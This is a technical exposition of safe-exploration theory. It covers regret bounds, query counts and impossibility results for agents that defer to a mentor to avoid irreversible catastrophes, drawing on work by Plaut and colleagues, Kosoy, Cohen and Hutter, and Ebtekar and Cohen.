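2. Toss a coin for each section to decide which action is safe there. The safe action has a payoff of 1 throughout the section.
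3. Give the other action a payoff of 1 at both edges of the section, falling in a straight line to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. Its average payoff is then 1 − L/(4f).
4. Let the mentor know every coin toss and always take the safe action.

Both actions are harmless at the edges, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. If the agent uses the mentor's answer from another section, the added risk is at most L times the distance to the nearest edge. The other section is at least that far away, so the added risk stays within the bound that local generalization allows.

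A query in one section reveals nothing about any other. In a section where it never queries, the agent has to guess and is wrong half the time on average. Watching for catastrophes would hardly help, because a single wrong action is so unlikely to cause one.

Suppose there are 100 million rounds, 10,000 queries and a million sections, with L = 1. Each section receives about 100 inputs, but at least 99% of sections never receive a query. The agent therefore takes the wrong action in about 50 million rounds, each with an average risk of one in 4 million. These risks add up to about 12.5, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^−12.5, or 1 in 270,000. Yet the agent does extremely well by the usual standard of average regret, because its average risk over all rounds is only one in 8 million.

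The number of sections matters because more sections make each mistake less dangerous, while fewer sections let the agent query a larger share of them. For the same number of rounds and queries, the results are:

| Sections | Share without a query | Average risk of a wrong action | Sum of the risks | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | at least 50% | 1 in 80,000 | about 312 | about 10⁻¹³⁶ |
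| 1 million | at least 99% | 1 in 4 million | about 12.5 | 1 in 270,000 |
| 100 million | at least 99.99% | 1 in 400 million | about 0.125 | 88% |

With one section per round, as in the last row, the sum of the risks stays near L/8 however long the run is, so this choice can't prove the theorem. Plaut and colleagues set the number of sections to the square root of the product of T and the number of queries, which gives the middle row. The sum is then about L/8 times the square root of the ratio of T to the number of queries, which grows without limit whenever queries are sublinear in T. With L = 1 and √T queries, the sum is 12.5 over 100 million rounds and 125 over a trillion.

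These figures come from an estimate that Plaut and colleagues use to explain the result. Their formal proof has looser constants. For the middle row, it guarantees only that the sum is at least about 0.77 and that the chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most about 46%. The looser constants don't affect the theorem, because the proven bound also grows without limit.

Local generalization limits how bad each mistake can be, but not how many there are. Nothing limits the number in this construction, because any combination of safe actions across the sections is possible. The VC dimension of the mentor's possible policies equals the number of sections, which grows with T. If the policy instead comes from a known class that is learnable in the standard online model, an algorithm by Plaut and colleagues achieves subconstant regret with a sublinear number of queries.

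### What the product leaves out

The product objective ignores ordinary reward, so a controller that can safely decline everything gets a perfect score by doing so. The objective is more useful where no action is known to be safe, such as in traffic, where a car can cause a crash whether or not it brakes. In slides for a 2025 talk, Plaut and colleagues list maximizing reward while avoiding catastrophe as future work, and their follow-up paper studies this problem in environments with irreversible transitions.

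The product also does not depend on how severe a catastrophe is. A controller with a 1% chance of wiping one customer's database gets the same score as one with a 1% chance of wiping every customer's. Because only the first catastrophe counts, a controller that stops after wiping one database also scores the same as one that goes on to wipe a thousand more. The score is therefore poorly suited to a hospital, which continues treating patients after a fatal error.

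An operator can partly solve this by counting each kind of catastrophe separately. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behavior can't depend on which harms they represent. Plaut and colleagues note that their algorithm's bounds therefore hold at the same time for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The same run can have separate guarantees for wiped and leaked databases, each relative to how well the mentor avoids that harm.

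### Counting total damage instead

Plaut and colleagues also give an additive version of regret, the sum of the mentor's payoffs minus the sum of the agent's. In the follow-up paper, they interpret this as the "total amount of irreversible damage" instead of the probability of a single catastrophic event. A payoff of 0.99 can then stand for a small but certain loss, such as 1% of a customer's records. This version suits the hospital better because later damage counts as much as earlier damage. The total must still go to zero as T grows.

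If the mentor is at least as safe as the agent in every round, the additive regret is never larger than the logarithmic regret, and it is much smaller only if the agent takes a very dangerous action. For example, if all the agent's payoffs are at least 0.5, the logarithmic regret is at most twice the additive regret. The impossibility theorem holds for both kinds of regret.

Additive and logarithmic regret can differ greatly if the mentor is imperfect. Suppose that over 1,000 rounds, the mentor has a payoff of 0.999 every time, while the agent has a payoff of 1 in 999 rounds and 0 in the other. Both sums are 999, so the additive regret is zero. The mentor would have had a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent is certain to cause one, so its logarithmic regret is infinite.

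## Asking a mentor about unfamiliar inputs

An agent that may query its mentor in only a small share of rounds must choose those rounds well. In the algorithm by Plaut and colleagues, an ordinary online learner predicts what the mentor would do, and the agent asks whenever it has no similar case to support the prediction. The guarantee assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the standard online model, which keeps wrong predictions rare. It also assumes local generalization, which limits the harm from each wrong prediction.

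### Local generalization as a formula

Describe each input as a list of n numbers, and let π(x) be the mentor's action for input x. Let μ(x, a) be the payoff of action a for input x. Local generalization holds if there is a constant L such that, for all inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between the two inputs. Both payoffs on the left are for the same input, x, and only the action differs. Payoffs may change from round to round, as long as the inequality holds in every round.

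A more common assumption is Lipschitz continuity, which requires |μ(x, a) − μ(x′, a)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖ for every action a. It compares the payoffs of one action on two inputs, whereas local generalization compares the payoffs of two actions on one input. In general, neither implies the other. If the mentor takes the same action everywhere, local generalization holds even if the payoffs change abruptly between inputs. Now suppose one action always has a payoff of 1 and another always has a payoff of 0.5. These payoffs are Lipschitz continuous, but if the mentor switches between the two actions without any pattern, the answer for one input doesn't help predict the answer for the next.

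Plaut and colleagues prove that Lipschitz continuity does imply local generalization, with 2L in place of L, if the mentor always takes the safest action. Suppose the agent faces x and takes π(x′), the mentor's action for x′, instead of π(x). Moving from x to x′ changes the payoff of either action by at most L times the distance. At x′, π(x′) is at least as safe as π(x), so at x the agent loses at most 2L times the distance by taking π(x′).

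### How the encoding decides whether it holds

If a doctor looking for cancer on X-rays can safely ignore a 3 mm spot, they can probably also safely ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. Suppose the doctor ignores spots of up to 3 mm and investigates larger ones, and ignoring a 3.1 mm spot would add two percentage points of risk. If size in millimetres is the only number in the encoding, L must be at least 0.2.

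Now suppose the risk jumps by two percentage points as soon as a spot exceeds 3 mm. The risks of a 3 mm spot and a 3.0001 mm spot then differ by two points, which requires an L of at least 200. Closer pairs require a larger L, so no constant is large enough. Plaut and colleagues respond that the problem is the encoding, because the two spots are not similar and a better encoding would reflect that. For example, we could add a second number that is 0 for spots of up to 3 mm and 1 for larger ones. Spots on opposite sides of the threshold are then at least 1 apart, so L = 0.02 is enough for the jump.

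Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so any encoding satisfies local generalization if it keeps inputs with different mentor actions at least 1/L apart. The assumption is therefore easy to satisfy in principle, but building such an encoding requires already knowing where the mentor's actions change, which is much of what the agent was supposed to learn.

The agent only has to measure how far a new input is from the nearest of certain earlier ones, which requires neither the encoding itself nor knowledge of L. Plaut and colleagues argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is easier than constructing a full encoding. That seems right, but the measure must still treat a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot as far apart if the risk jumps between them.

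### The algorithm

The designer chooses a distance ε and an average number k of random checks over T rounds. The agent keeps a list of the inputs it asked about because they were unfamiliar, together with the mentor's answers. Each round then goes as follows:

1. An input arrives, and the default learner, which is an ordinary online learning algorithm, predicts the mentor's action.
2. The agent searches its list for an input within ε of the new one for which the mentor's action was the predicted action.
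3. If there is none, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and adds the input to its list.
4. If there is one, the agent takes the predicted action.
5. With probability k/T, whatever happened in the other steps, the default learner receives the mentor's action for this input. If the agent hasn't already asked for it, it asks now.

Suppose the inputs are payments and ε corresponds to $100. The mentor has approved a payment of $4,000 and declined one of $4,150. A payment of $4,120 arrives. If the default learner predicts "decline", the agent declines, because the declined payment is only $30 away. If it predicts "run", the agent asks the mentor, because the nearest approved payment is $120 away. For a payment of $4,090, the agent would follow either prediction, because it has an example of each within $100. The agent can therefore act wrongly only on payments like this one, close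 to where the mentor's answers change.

The random checks are necessary because the agent never observes payoffs. Without the checks, the default learner would see answers only for unfamiliar inputs, and its errors on familiar ones would stay hidden. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem for classifiers based on large language models, where an agent either calls a costly expert or guesses and gets no feedback. It assumes that inputs are independent draws from one unknown distribution, whereas the algorithm above also has guarantees against adversaries.

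### Number of errors times cost per error

To bound the agent's regret, consider what can happen in one round:

- The default learner predicts the mentor's action. The agent takes that action whether or not it asks, so it loses nothing.
- The prediction is wrong and the agent finds no supporting example. It asks and loses nothing.
- The prediction is wrong and the agent finds a supporting example x′ within ε. The predicted action is then π(x′), so by local generalization its payoff is at most Lε below that of the mentor's action.

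The expected additive regret is therefore at most Lε times the expected number of wrong predictions. For logarithmic regret, the bound is that product divided by the smallest possible payoff of any action, which must be positive.

The class of policies contains the mentor's policy, so the mistake bounds for the realizable case apply. This assumption does not imply that the mentor's policy is safe. If the default learner received an answer in each of k rounds, it would make on the order of d log k + 1/σ mistakes against a smooth adversary, where d is the VC dimension and σ limits how concentrated the inputs can be. In the algorithm, it receives answers in about k of the T rounds. The agent picks these rounds at random, so each error in a checked round corresponds on average to T/k errors overall. The expected number of wrong predictions is therefore of order (T/k)(d log k + 1/σ).

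For example, suppose the agent runs for 100 million rounds and checks one round in a hundred. If the default learner makes 20 mistakes on average in the checked rounds, it makes about 2,000 in total. With L = 1 and ε = 0.0001, each mistake adds at most one in 10,000 to the risk of catastrophe, so together they add at most 0.2. The agent can thus be wrong thousands of times and still have a good chance of never causing a catastrophe.

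### How many queries it needs

On average, k of the queries are random checks. The agent also asks when it finds no supporting example. Plaut and colleagues point out that the inputs on its list need not be more than ε apart. Suppose ε is $100, the mentor has approved a payment of $4,000, and the default learner predicts "decline" for $4,001. If no declined payment is within $100, the agent asks, although it asked about almost the same payment before.

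They therefore divide these queries by whether the prediction was right. Queries after a wrong prediction can't outnumber the wrong predictions, which the previous argument limits. If the prediction was right, the new input must be more than ε from every input on the list with the same mentor action. Only a limited number of points can be that far apart. Between 0 and 1, for example, at most 100 points can all be more than 0.01 apart. In n dimensions, the limit is of order (D/ε)^n for inputs that are at most D apart, and it applies separately to each action.

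This bounds the average number of queries, but an operator may want a fixed limit on the mentor's workload. If the average is at most q over T rounds, then by Markov's inequality the chance of needing more than √(qT) queries is at most √(q/T). When regret is measured as a difference of products, an agent that stops asking after √(qT) queries has a worst-case regret at most √(q/T) higher than it would without the limit. With an average of a million queries over 100 million rounds, the operator could set the limit at 10 million, but this could raise the worst-case regret by as much as 0.1.

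### The two theorems

A smaller ε makes each error cheaper but leads to more queries about unfamiliar inputs, and a larger k makes errors rarer but adds checks. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues choose ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The errors are then of order T^(1/(2n+2)) (d log T + 1/σ). Multiplying by Lε gives these bounds, up to constants:

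- additive regret of L × T^(−1/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ);
- T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + D^n) queries.

The regret and the share of rounds with a query both go to zero as T grows. If the adversary can pick any input, the same bounds hold without the 1/σ terms and with d as the Littlestone dimension.

Their earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proves a regret bound of order (dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T, with a number of queries that grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms. These exponents give lower regret but more queries than those in the later paper. For one-dimensional inputs and 100 million rounds, with L, d and all other constants set to 1, the earlier bounds give queries in 4.6% of rounds and a regret of 0.04, while the later ones give 1% and 0.18. However, the earlier regret bound multiplies by 1/σ, while the later one adds it.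 With σ = 0.01, the regret bounds become about 4 and 1.2. Both exceed 1, so neither limits the chance of a catastrophe.

The later theorem is also more general. The earlier one covers only one default learner, a version of the Hedge algorithm, which keeps a weight for each policy and lowers it when the policy is wrong. The later proof works for any default learner that has a bound on its mistakes and queries, so a better learner would give a better bound.

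Both theorems are for two actions. To handle more, Plaut and colleagues run one copy of the algorithm for each action, and each copy predicts whether the mentor would take that action. The agent asks the mentor if any copy would ask, or if the copies predict that the mentor would take none of the actions. Both bounds then grow in proportion to the number of actions.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because of the computation it requires. Against a smooth adversary, with d = 3 and 100 million rounds, the default learner they suggest may have to keep weights for about 7 × 10²⁸ policies.

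### The cost of dimension

The bounds get worse quickly as n, the number of dimensions in the encoding, grows. The next table is for 100 million rounds, with L, d and all other constants set to 1 and without the 1/σ terms.

| Dimensions | Distance ε | Share of rounds with a query | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 5% | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 43% | 8 |

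A bound above 1 places no limit on the chance of catastrophe, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at this horizon in three or more dimensions. With ten dimensions, it gives none even though the agent asks in almost half of all rounds. The query rate and the regret bound fall very slowly as the horizon T grows. Queries fall to 1% of rounds when T reaches 100^(2n+2), which is 10⁸ for one dimension and 10⁴⁴ for ten. The regret bound falls to 0.01 when T reaches about 10¹⁴ for one dimension and about 10⁹⁶ for ten.

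Other choices of ε and k can't avoid this. Suppose the agent makes q queries. To keep the number of unfamiliar inputs below q, ε can't be much smaller than q^(−1/n). With at most q random checks, the number of errors is of order T/q. The product of ε and the number of errors is then of order T/q^(1+1/n), which goes to zero only if q grows faster than T^(n/(n+1)). For ten dimensions and 100 million rounds, that threshold is about 19 million queries.

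Changing the scale of the encoding doesn't help either. Doubling all distances halves L, but it also lets 2^n times as many inputs be more than ε apart.

The number of dimensions matters less if the inputs that occur are concentrated in a small part of the space, because the agent asks only about those. Plaut and colleagues also suggest giving the agent a set of answered examples before it starts. They think this could improve the bounds significantly, because the agent would not have to cover the whole space with its own queries.

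Another acknowledged limitation is that the agent must measure distances perfectly. The bound of Lε applies only if the supporting example really is within ε. If the agent mistakes an unfamiliar input for a familiar one and also predicts wrongly, the risk in that round can be as high as 100%. The opposite mistake only leads to an unnecessary query. An imperfect detector should therefore err towards asking, although this adds to an already large number of queries.

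### Restarting with longer horizons

The algorithm sets both ε and k from T. An agent that doesn't know T can use the doubling trick from the previous section, with horizons of T₀, 2T₀, 4T₀ and so on.

The bounds on regret for these runs add up. Let c = 1/(2n+2), and ignore the logarithm for now. The first run's bound is proportional to T₀^(−c), and each later bound is 2^(−c) times the one before. The sum over an endless series of runs is therefore

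T₀^(−c) × (1 + 2^(−c) + 2^(−2c) + …) = T₀^(−c)/(1 − 2^(−c)).

This is finite, so the agent's lifetime excess risk over the mentor's has a limit. It would have no limit if each restart used the same horizon, because every run would add the same amount. With growing horizons, the lifetime total can still be 6.3 times the first run's bound for one dimension and 32 times for ten. The logarithm also grows with each new horizon, which makes the total somewhat larger.

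Including the logarithm, the totals for one dimension are as follows, again with all constants set to 1 and without the 1/σ term:

| First horizon | Queries in the first run | Bound for the first run | Bound for an endless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 1 million | 0.18 | 1.4 |
| 10¹² | 1 billion | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 10¹⁴ | 32 billion | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 10¹⁸ | 32 trillion | 0.001 | 0.009 |

An agent that starts with a plan for 100 million rounds has no useful lifetime guarantee. Most of the risk comes early, when ε is still large, so an agent has to start with a plan for nearly 10¹⁸ rounds to keep its lifetime excess risk below 1%. That means asking tens of trillions of questions in the first run.

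The restarts are much less of a problem for the number of queries. In one dimension, the total number of queries by the end of any run is at most about 2.5 times the number made in that run, so the share of rounds with a query still goes to zero.

### Why a simple policy class is not enough

The previous section's impossibility theorem covers the case where local generalization holds but the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Each error then does little harm, but there are too many of them. Plaut and colleagues prove a second impossibility theorem for the reverse case, where the policy is simple but local generalization fails. In that case, any one of the few errors can be catastrophic.

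The inputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is as smooth as inputs can be. The mentor takes action 1 if the input falls in a certain interval and action 0 otherwise, so the class of such policies has a VC dimension of only 2. Matching the mentor has a payoff of 1, and any other action has a payoff of 0. Local generalization fails at the edges of the interval, because two inputs on opposite sides of an edge can be arbitrarily close, yet taking the mentor's action for one on the other means certain catastrophe.

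Divide the range into a million equal sections and let the mentor's interval be one of them, picked at random. Suppose there are 100 million rounds and the agent makes 10,000 queries. A query reveals only whether its own section is the special one, so the agent has at most a 1% chance of finding it. About 100 inputs will fall in that section. If the agent hasn't found it, it can go wrong in two ways:

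- It takes action 0 in every section it hasn't asked about. It then causes a catastrophe at the first unqueried input in the special section.
- It tries action 1 in a section it hasn't asked about. This is a catastrophe unless the section happens to be the special one, which has a chance of about one in a million.

The agent therefore has about a 99% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the mentor never causes one. For any agent whose number of queries is sublinear in T, the number of sections can grow faster than the number of queries but more slowly than T. The worst-case probability of catastrophe then goes to 1.

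This class is easy by the usual standard, because a learner that sees every answer would make only on the order of log T mistakes on such inputs. But as with the band of dangerous payments, the learner discovers the interval by making a mistake, and here the first mistake is catastrophic.

A finite class of N policies doesn't need local generalization, because an agent that uses the enumeration algorithm always takes the mentor's action and asks at most N − 1 times. For larger classes, Plaut and colleagues expect that some other assumption must replace local generalization. They mention Bayesian inference, in which the agent would start with probabilities for the possible environments and update them. They avoided it because the calculations are often intractable, but they think it is too early to rule it out.

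### Adversarial inputs and finite VC dimension

The main theorems cover classes with finite VC dimension when inputs are smooth, and classes with finite Littlestone dimension when inputs are arbitrary. They don't cover arbitrary inputs for classes such as real-valued payment limits, where the Littlestone dimension is infinite and an adversary can make any standard learner wrong in every round.

With a mentor and local generalization, however, this class is learnable even against that adversary. To keep causing errors, the adversary must place its inputs closer and closer to the limit, where the wrong action adds hardly any risk. Plaut and colleagues use this in a different algorithm for one-dimensional inputs, which has no default learner:

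1. The agent divides the range of inputs into buckets of length 1/g, where g is a number the designer chooses.
2. It asks about the first input in each bucket and uses the mentor's answer for later inputs in the same bucket.
3. Once it has used a bucket T/g times, it splits the bucket in half. If a half contains no earlier query, it asks about the next input there.

The agent can be wrong only in a bucket that contains a point where the mentor's action changes. In a bucket of length 1/g, each error adds at most L/g to the loss, and at most T/g errors occur before the bucket splits. Each split halves the maximum loss per error, so the total loss for each change point is at most (T/g) × (L/g) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2LT/g². Each split takes T/g rounds, so there are at most g splits, which keeps the number of queries to order g.

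Unlike the main theorems, this bound has explicit constants. For inputs between 0 and 1, the agent makes at most 5g queries. With one payment limit, 100 million rounds, L = 1 and g = 1 million, it makes at most 5 million queries and its regret is at most 0.0002. Reducing g to 100,000 lowers the maximum number of queries to 500,000 but raises the bound on regret to 0.02. Whenever g grows faster than √T but more slowly than T, the regret goes to zero and the number of queries is sublinear in T.

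Local generalization requires the danger to rise gradually above the limit. If a payment one cent over the limit empties the account, it fails for payments encoded by amount, just as it did for X-ray spots encoded by size.

The same calculation doesn't work for two-dimensional inputs, where the mentor's action can change along a line that crosses about √q of the q square buckets. With up to T/q errors in each of these buckets and a loss of up to L/√q per error, the total is up to LT/q, which can't go to zero if the number of queries is sublinear. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether some other algorithm can achieve subconstant regret with sublinear queries for every class of finite VC dimension when an adversary chooses the inputs.

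## Mentors in environments with irreversible transitions

The guarantees in the previous section compare the agent with its mentor on the same inputs. This can hide a catastrophe if the agent's actions determine which inputs come next. Suppose the agent wipes a payroll database on its first day, which the mentor would not have done. From then on, the two are compared on an empty database, where the mentor could do no better, so the comparison shows hardly any difference.

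### When the mentor would have gone elsewhere

The standard model for this problem is a Markov decision process. In each round, the agent is in some state, such as "payroll intact, backup one day old". It picks an action and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state. Some groups of states may be impossible to leave, and nobody resets the agent to its starting point.

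Plaut and colleagues therefore compare two separate runs from the same starting state, one controlled by the agent and one by the mentor. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's. In the Heaven or Hell problem, if the mentor reaches heaven and the agent goes to hell, the agent's regret is T − 1.

Judging an agent only from wherever it has ended up can make catastrophe inevitable. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents whose expected future reward approaches the best still attainable from their current position, in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because any untested course of action might be better. They prove that every event then either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. The agent therefore ends up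 either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself. The result assumes that no available course of action brings almost the maximum reward forever, since an agent that knew of one could stop exploring.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm for avoiding catastrophe also works unchanged in a Markov decision process. They prove this with a general reduction. If an algorithm's additive regret in the catastrophe problem is at most R for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, then its regret in a Markov decision process is at most (T + 1)R, which is sublinear in T when R is subconstant.

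This doesn't mean that avoiding catastrophe in one particular environment brings a high reward. A controller that declines everything earns nothing, but it also fails the condition, because R has to cover every payoff function, including those under which declining is dangerous.

The proof divides regret into two parts. In a given round, let s be the agent's state, a its action, and s′ the state the mentor would have reached in its own run. If r is the reward and π the mentor's policy, then

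r(s′, π(s′)) − r(s, a) = [r(s′, π(s′)) − r(s, π(s))] + [r(s, π(s)) − r(s, a)].

The first bracket is state-based regret, which measures how much less reward the mentor would get in the agent's state than in its own. The second is action-based regret, which measures how much less reward the agent gets than the mentor would in the agent's state. For example, if the mentor would get 0.9 in its own state and 0.6 in the agent's state, and the agent gets 0.5, the state-based regret is 0.3 and the action-based regret is 0.1.

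If rewards satisfy local generalization, they can serve as payoffs, so the total action-based regret is at most R. The state-based part takes more work:

1. For each round, take the set of states for which the agent's chance of being there differs most from the mentor's. Call this difference Δ. It starts at zero because both runs start in the same way.
2. Δ can grow in a round only if the agent's action leads to different next states from the mentor's action.
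3. For any set of states X, define an action's payoff as the probability that it leads into X. The set may change from round to round. The total growth of Δ is then at most the additive regret for some payoff function of this kind, which is at most R.
4. Δ therefore never exceeds R. Rewards are at most 1, so being in different states costs the agent at most R per round on average, or TR in total.

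Step 3 works because the agent's guarantee covers every suitable payoff function at once, even one that exists only in the proof.

The same argument limits the chance of catastrophe directly. Let X be the states that follow a catastrophe, and suppose that no action leads out of them. An agent that enters X is then still there in the last round, so its chance of ever having a catastrophe is at most R higher than the mentor's.

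Sublinear regret is also a more demanding goal here than when the agent and mentor faced the same inputs. Suppose the mentor earns 1 in every round, and the agent has a 1% chance of falling into a trap in the first round and earning nothing from then on. Over a million rounds, the agent's expected regret is about 10,000 even if it otherwise acts perfectly. For regret per round to go to zero, the chance of such an early disaster has to go to zero too.

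### The theorem for infinite state spaces

With the algorithm from the previous section, the regret is of order

L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ),

and the bound on queries is the same as before. The number of states can be infinite, which matters because an agent in the real world may never see exactly the same state twice. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The mentor's policy comes from a known class. As before, finite VC dimension is enough if the transitions are smooth, and otherwise the class needs finite Littlestone dimension.
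- Transitions satisfy local generalization. If the agent uses the mentor's action for a different state, the probability of reaching any given set of next states changes by at most L times the distance between the two states.
- The agent sees the full state and, as before, measures distances perfectly.

This version doesn't require local generalization for rewards, because the agent rarely departs from the mentor's action and each departure lowers the immediate reward by at most 1.

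Requiring smooth transitions strongly restricts the traps an environment can contain. No action can make a region more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so a trap, a region the agent can never leave, must have a probability of at least σ under that distribution. With σ = 0.01, that minimum is 1%, which rules out a single fatal state in a continuous space. A designer who expects such states needs the version with finite Littlestone dimension.

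The average regret per round has the same bound as the total regret in the catastrophe problem. With the constants from the previous section, this bound is also useless for 100 million rounds in three or more dimensions, because no agent can lose more than 1 per round.

The proof limits the difference between the agent's reward and the mentor's in both directions, so the agent can't do much better than its mentor either. If the mentor earns 0.5 per round in an environment where 0.9 is possible, the agent's average also approaches 0.5. The agent learns only from the mentor's actions, not from the rewards.

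### Delegating actions that might be traps

An agent that knows more at the start can do better than its mentor. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent starts with a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes how the environment works and how the mentor, which Kosoy calls an advisor, behaves in each state. The numbers of states and actions are finite. The mentor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must take an action that is optimal in the long term with probability greater than ε.

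The agent then does the following:

1. At regular intervals, it picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and plans to follow the policy that is optimal under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe whichever hypothesis is true, because the mentor never enters a trap.
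3. If not, the agent lets the mentor act and observes what it does.
4. After each round, the agent updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis with a probability below η.

If discarding a hypothesis leaves the agent without a plan, the agent takes any action that passes the check until the next interval, or else lets the mentor act.

The agent can fall into a trap only if it discards the true hypothesis. With N hypotheses, this happens with probability at most η(N − 1), averaged over the hypotheses. Each time the agent asks the mentor to act, it expects to learn at least a certain amount about which hypothesis is true. The total amount to learn is limited, so the number of requests is of order (ln N)/(ηε). With ten hypotheses, η = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the chance of entering a trap is at most 0.9% and the number of requests is of order 23,000, however long the agent runs.

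Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy instead of the mentor. In a world without traps, a mentor that acts at random meets both requirements, and the agent can still learn to act almost optimally. Discounting future rewards gives the agent an effective horizon, and the bound on average regret falls in inverse proportion to its fourth root. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and the remaining factors set to 1, the bound is 73% for a horizon of 100 million, compared with 1% from the fourth root alone. It reaches 1% only for a horizon of about 3 × 10¹⁵.

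An agent can also ask what would happen if it followed a policy, instead of asking what to do. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019), the learner specifies a policy and requests a roll-out, a sequence of transitions that results from following it. For a large class of environments with traps, their algorithm has what they call active regret of order √T over T rounds and requests on the order of log T transitions. For 100 million rounds, these are 10,000 and 18, ignoring constants. The bound also depends on a property of the environment, and Plaut and colleagues note that it assumes a finite number of states. The source of the roll-outs doesn't need to know which actions are good, but it must show the consequences of a policy before the learner takes the risk itself. For a database controller, a realistic test copy of the database might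 do this.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows environments in which the next observation can depend on the entire past. The agent starts with probabilities for a countable, possibly infinite set of world-models, which must include the true one, and updates these probabilities as it observes more. To choose an action, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, then picks the policy whose worst-case reward across these models is highest.

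Suppose three models have probabilities of 70%, 26% and 4%, and β is 0.95. The agent considers only the first two, which together cover 96%. One policy would earn 0.9 in the first model and 0.2 in the second, while another would earn 0.6 and 0.5. An agent that maximized the probability-weighted average over these two models would choose the first policy, but the pessimistic agent chooses the second, because its worst case is 0.5 instead of 0.2. The pessimistic agent ignores the third model, even if that model predicts disaster. A larger β makes the agent more cautious.

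The agent also keeps a set of models of the mentor. In each round it samples one of these and one world-model, and calculates the reward the mentor would get under them. It lets the mentor act if that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case reward is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove a safety guarantee that doesn't require anyone to define catastrophe for the agent. For any event E that is simple enough to compute, consider an "alarm model" that matches the true environment until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before E happens, no observation can count against the alarm model without counting equally against the true one. While the agent considers the alarm model, any action that would cause E has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

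The chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the alarm model's initial probability. If w is one in a million, keeping this bound below 1% requires the considered models to cover all but one part in 100 million. If the mentor never causes E, the same bound applies to the chance that E ever happens. The mentor only has to avoid the catastrophe and does not need to recognize every action that would lead to it.

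The guarantee for reward is weaker. In the limit, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's from the agent's current position, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. This doesn't limit the total number of queries, since probabilities that go to zero can have an infinite sum. Cohen and Hutter give no bounds for a finite number of rounds, and their agent is practical only with very simple sets of models.

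The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, and the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between them. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however large β is.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter's agent, Mentee, instead leaves exploration to the mentor. It estimates how much its beliefs would change after bursts of exploration of various lengths, and the larger the expected change, the more likely it is to hand control to the mentor. In the limit, it also performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of handing over control goes to zero. In an experiment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the agents that explore everything. Its guarantee concerns reward, so its safety during exploration depends on how safely the mentor acts.

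### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is similarly cautious without searching for the worst model. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L, for a large L. So an agent that has only seen rewards between 0 and 1 has little to gain from a new situation and possibly a lot to lose.

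The agent normally maximizes its expected future reward, but a mentor takes over in two cases:

- If the expected reward falls to −1 or below, a mentor acts for one round, and the agent then checks again.
- At random times, a mentor takes over to explore. In round t this happens with probability t^(−1/3), and the mentor stays in control for a period that grows with the logarithm of t.

The agent can have several mentors, and it learns to do about as well as the best of them would from its current position. Over T rounds, the number in which it falls noticeably short grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε) for any ε > 0. The expected number of safety handovers is bounded even in an endless run, but the number of random handovers is not. With a discount factor of 0.99, the mentor controls about 25% of rounds near the billionth and about 4% near the trillionth.

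The low rewards make a small probability of disaster decisive. With L = 1,024, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to lower the expected reward to −1. The agent's prior includes every computable environment, with more weight on those with shorter programs. It therefore includes alarm models that predict −L forever after an event E. If the shortest program that recognizes E has K bits, these models keep a probability of at least about 2^(−K) until E happens.

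Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K+C), where C is an unknown constant, the agent never takes an action that triggers E unless a mentor has done so first. A larger L requires more precedents. If L is 1,000 times this minimum, E must have happened at least 36 times before the agent can trigger it.

This can prevent the first catastrophe only if the catastrophe is recognizable before the agent acts. Suppose a short program can tell from the history and the chosen action that the action will wipe a database. The agent then never takes such an action unless a mentor has already done so. But suppose a hidden fault makes an apparently routine update wipe the database, and this becomes clear only from the next observation. The theorem then guarantees only that the agent immediately yields to a mentor once the loss is visible, so the mentor can shut it down before it does further damage.

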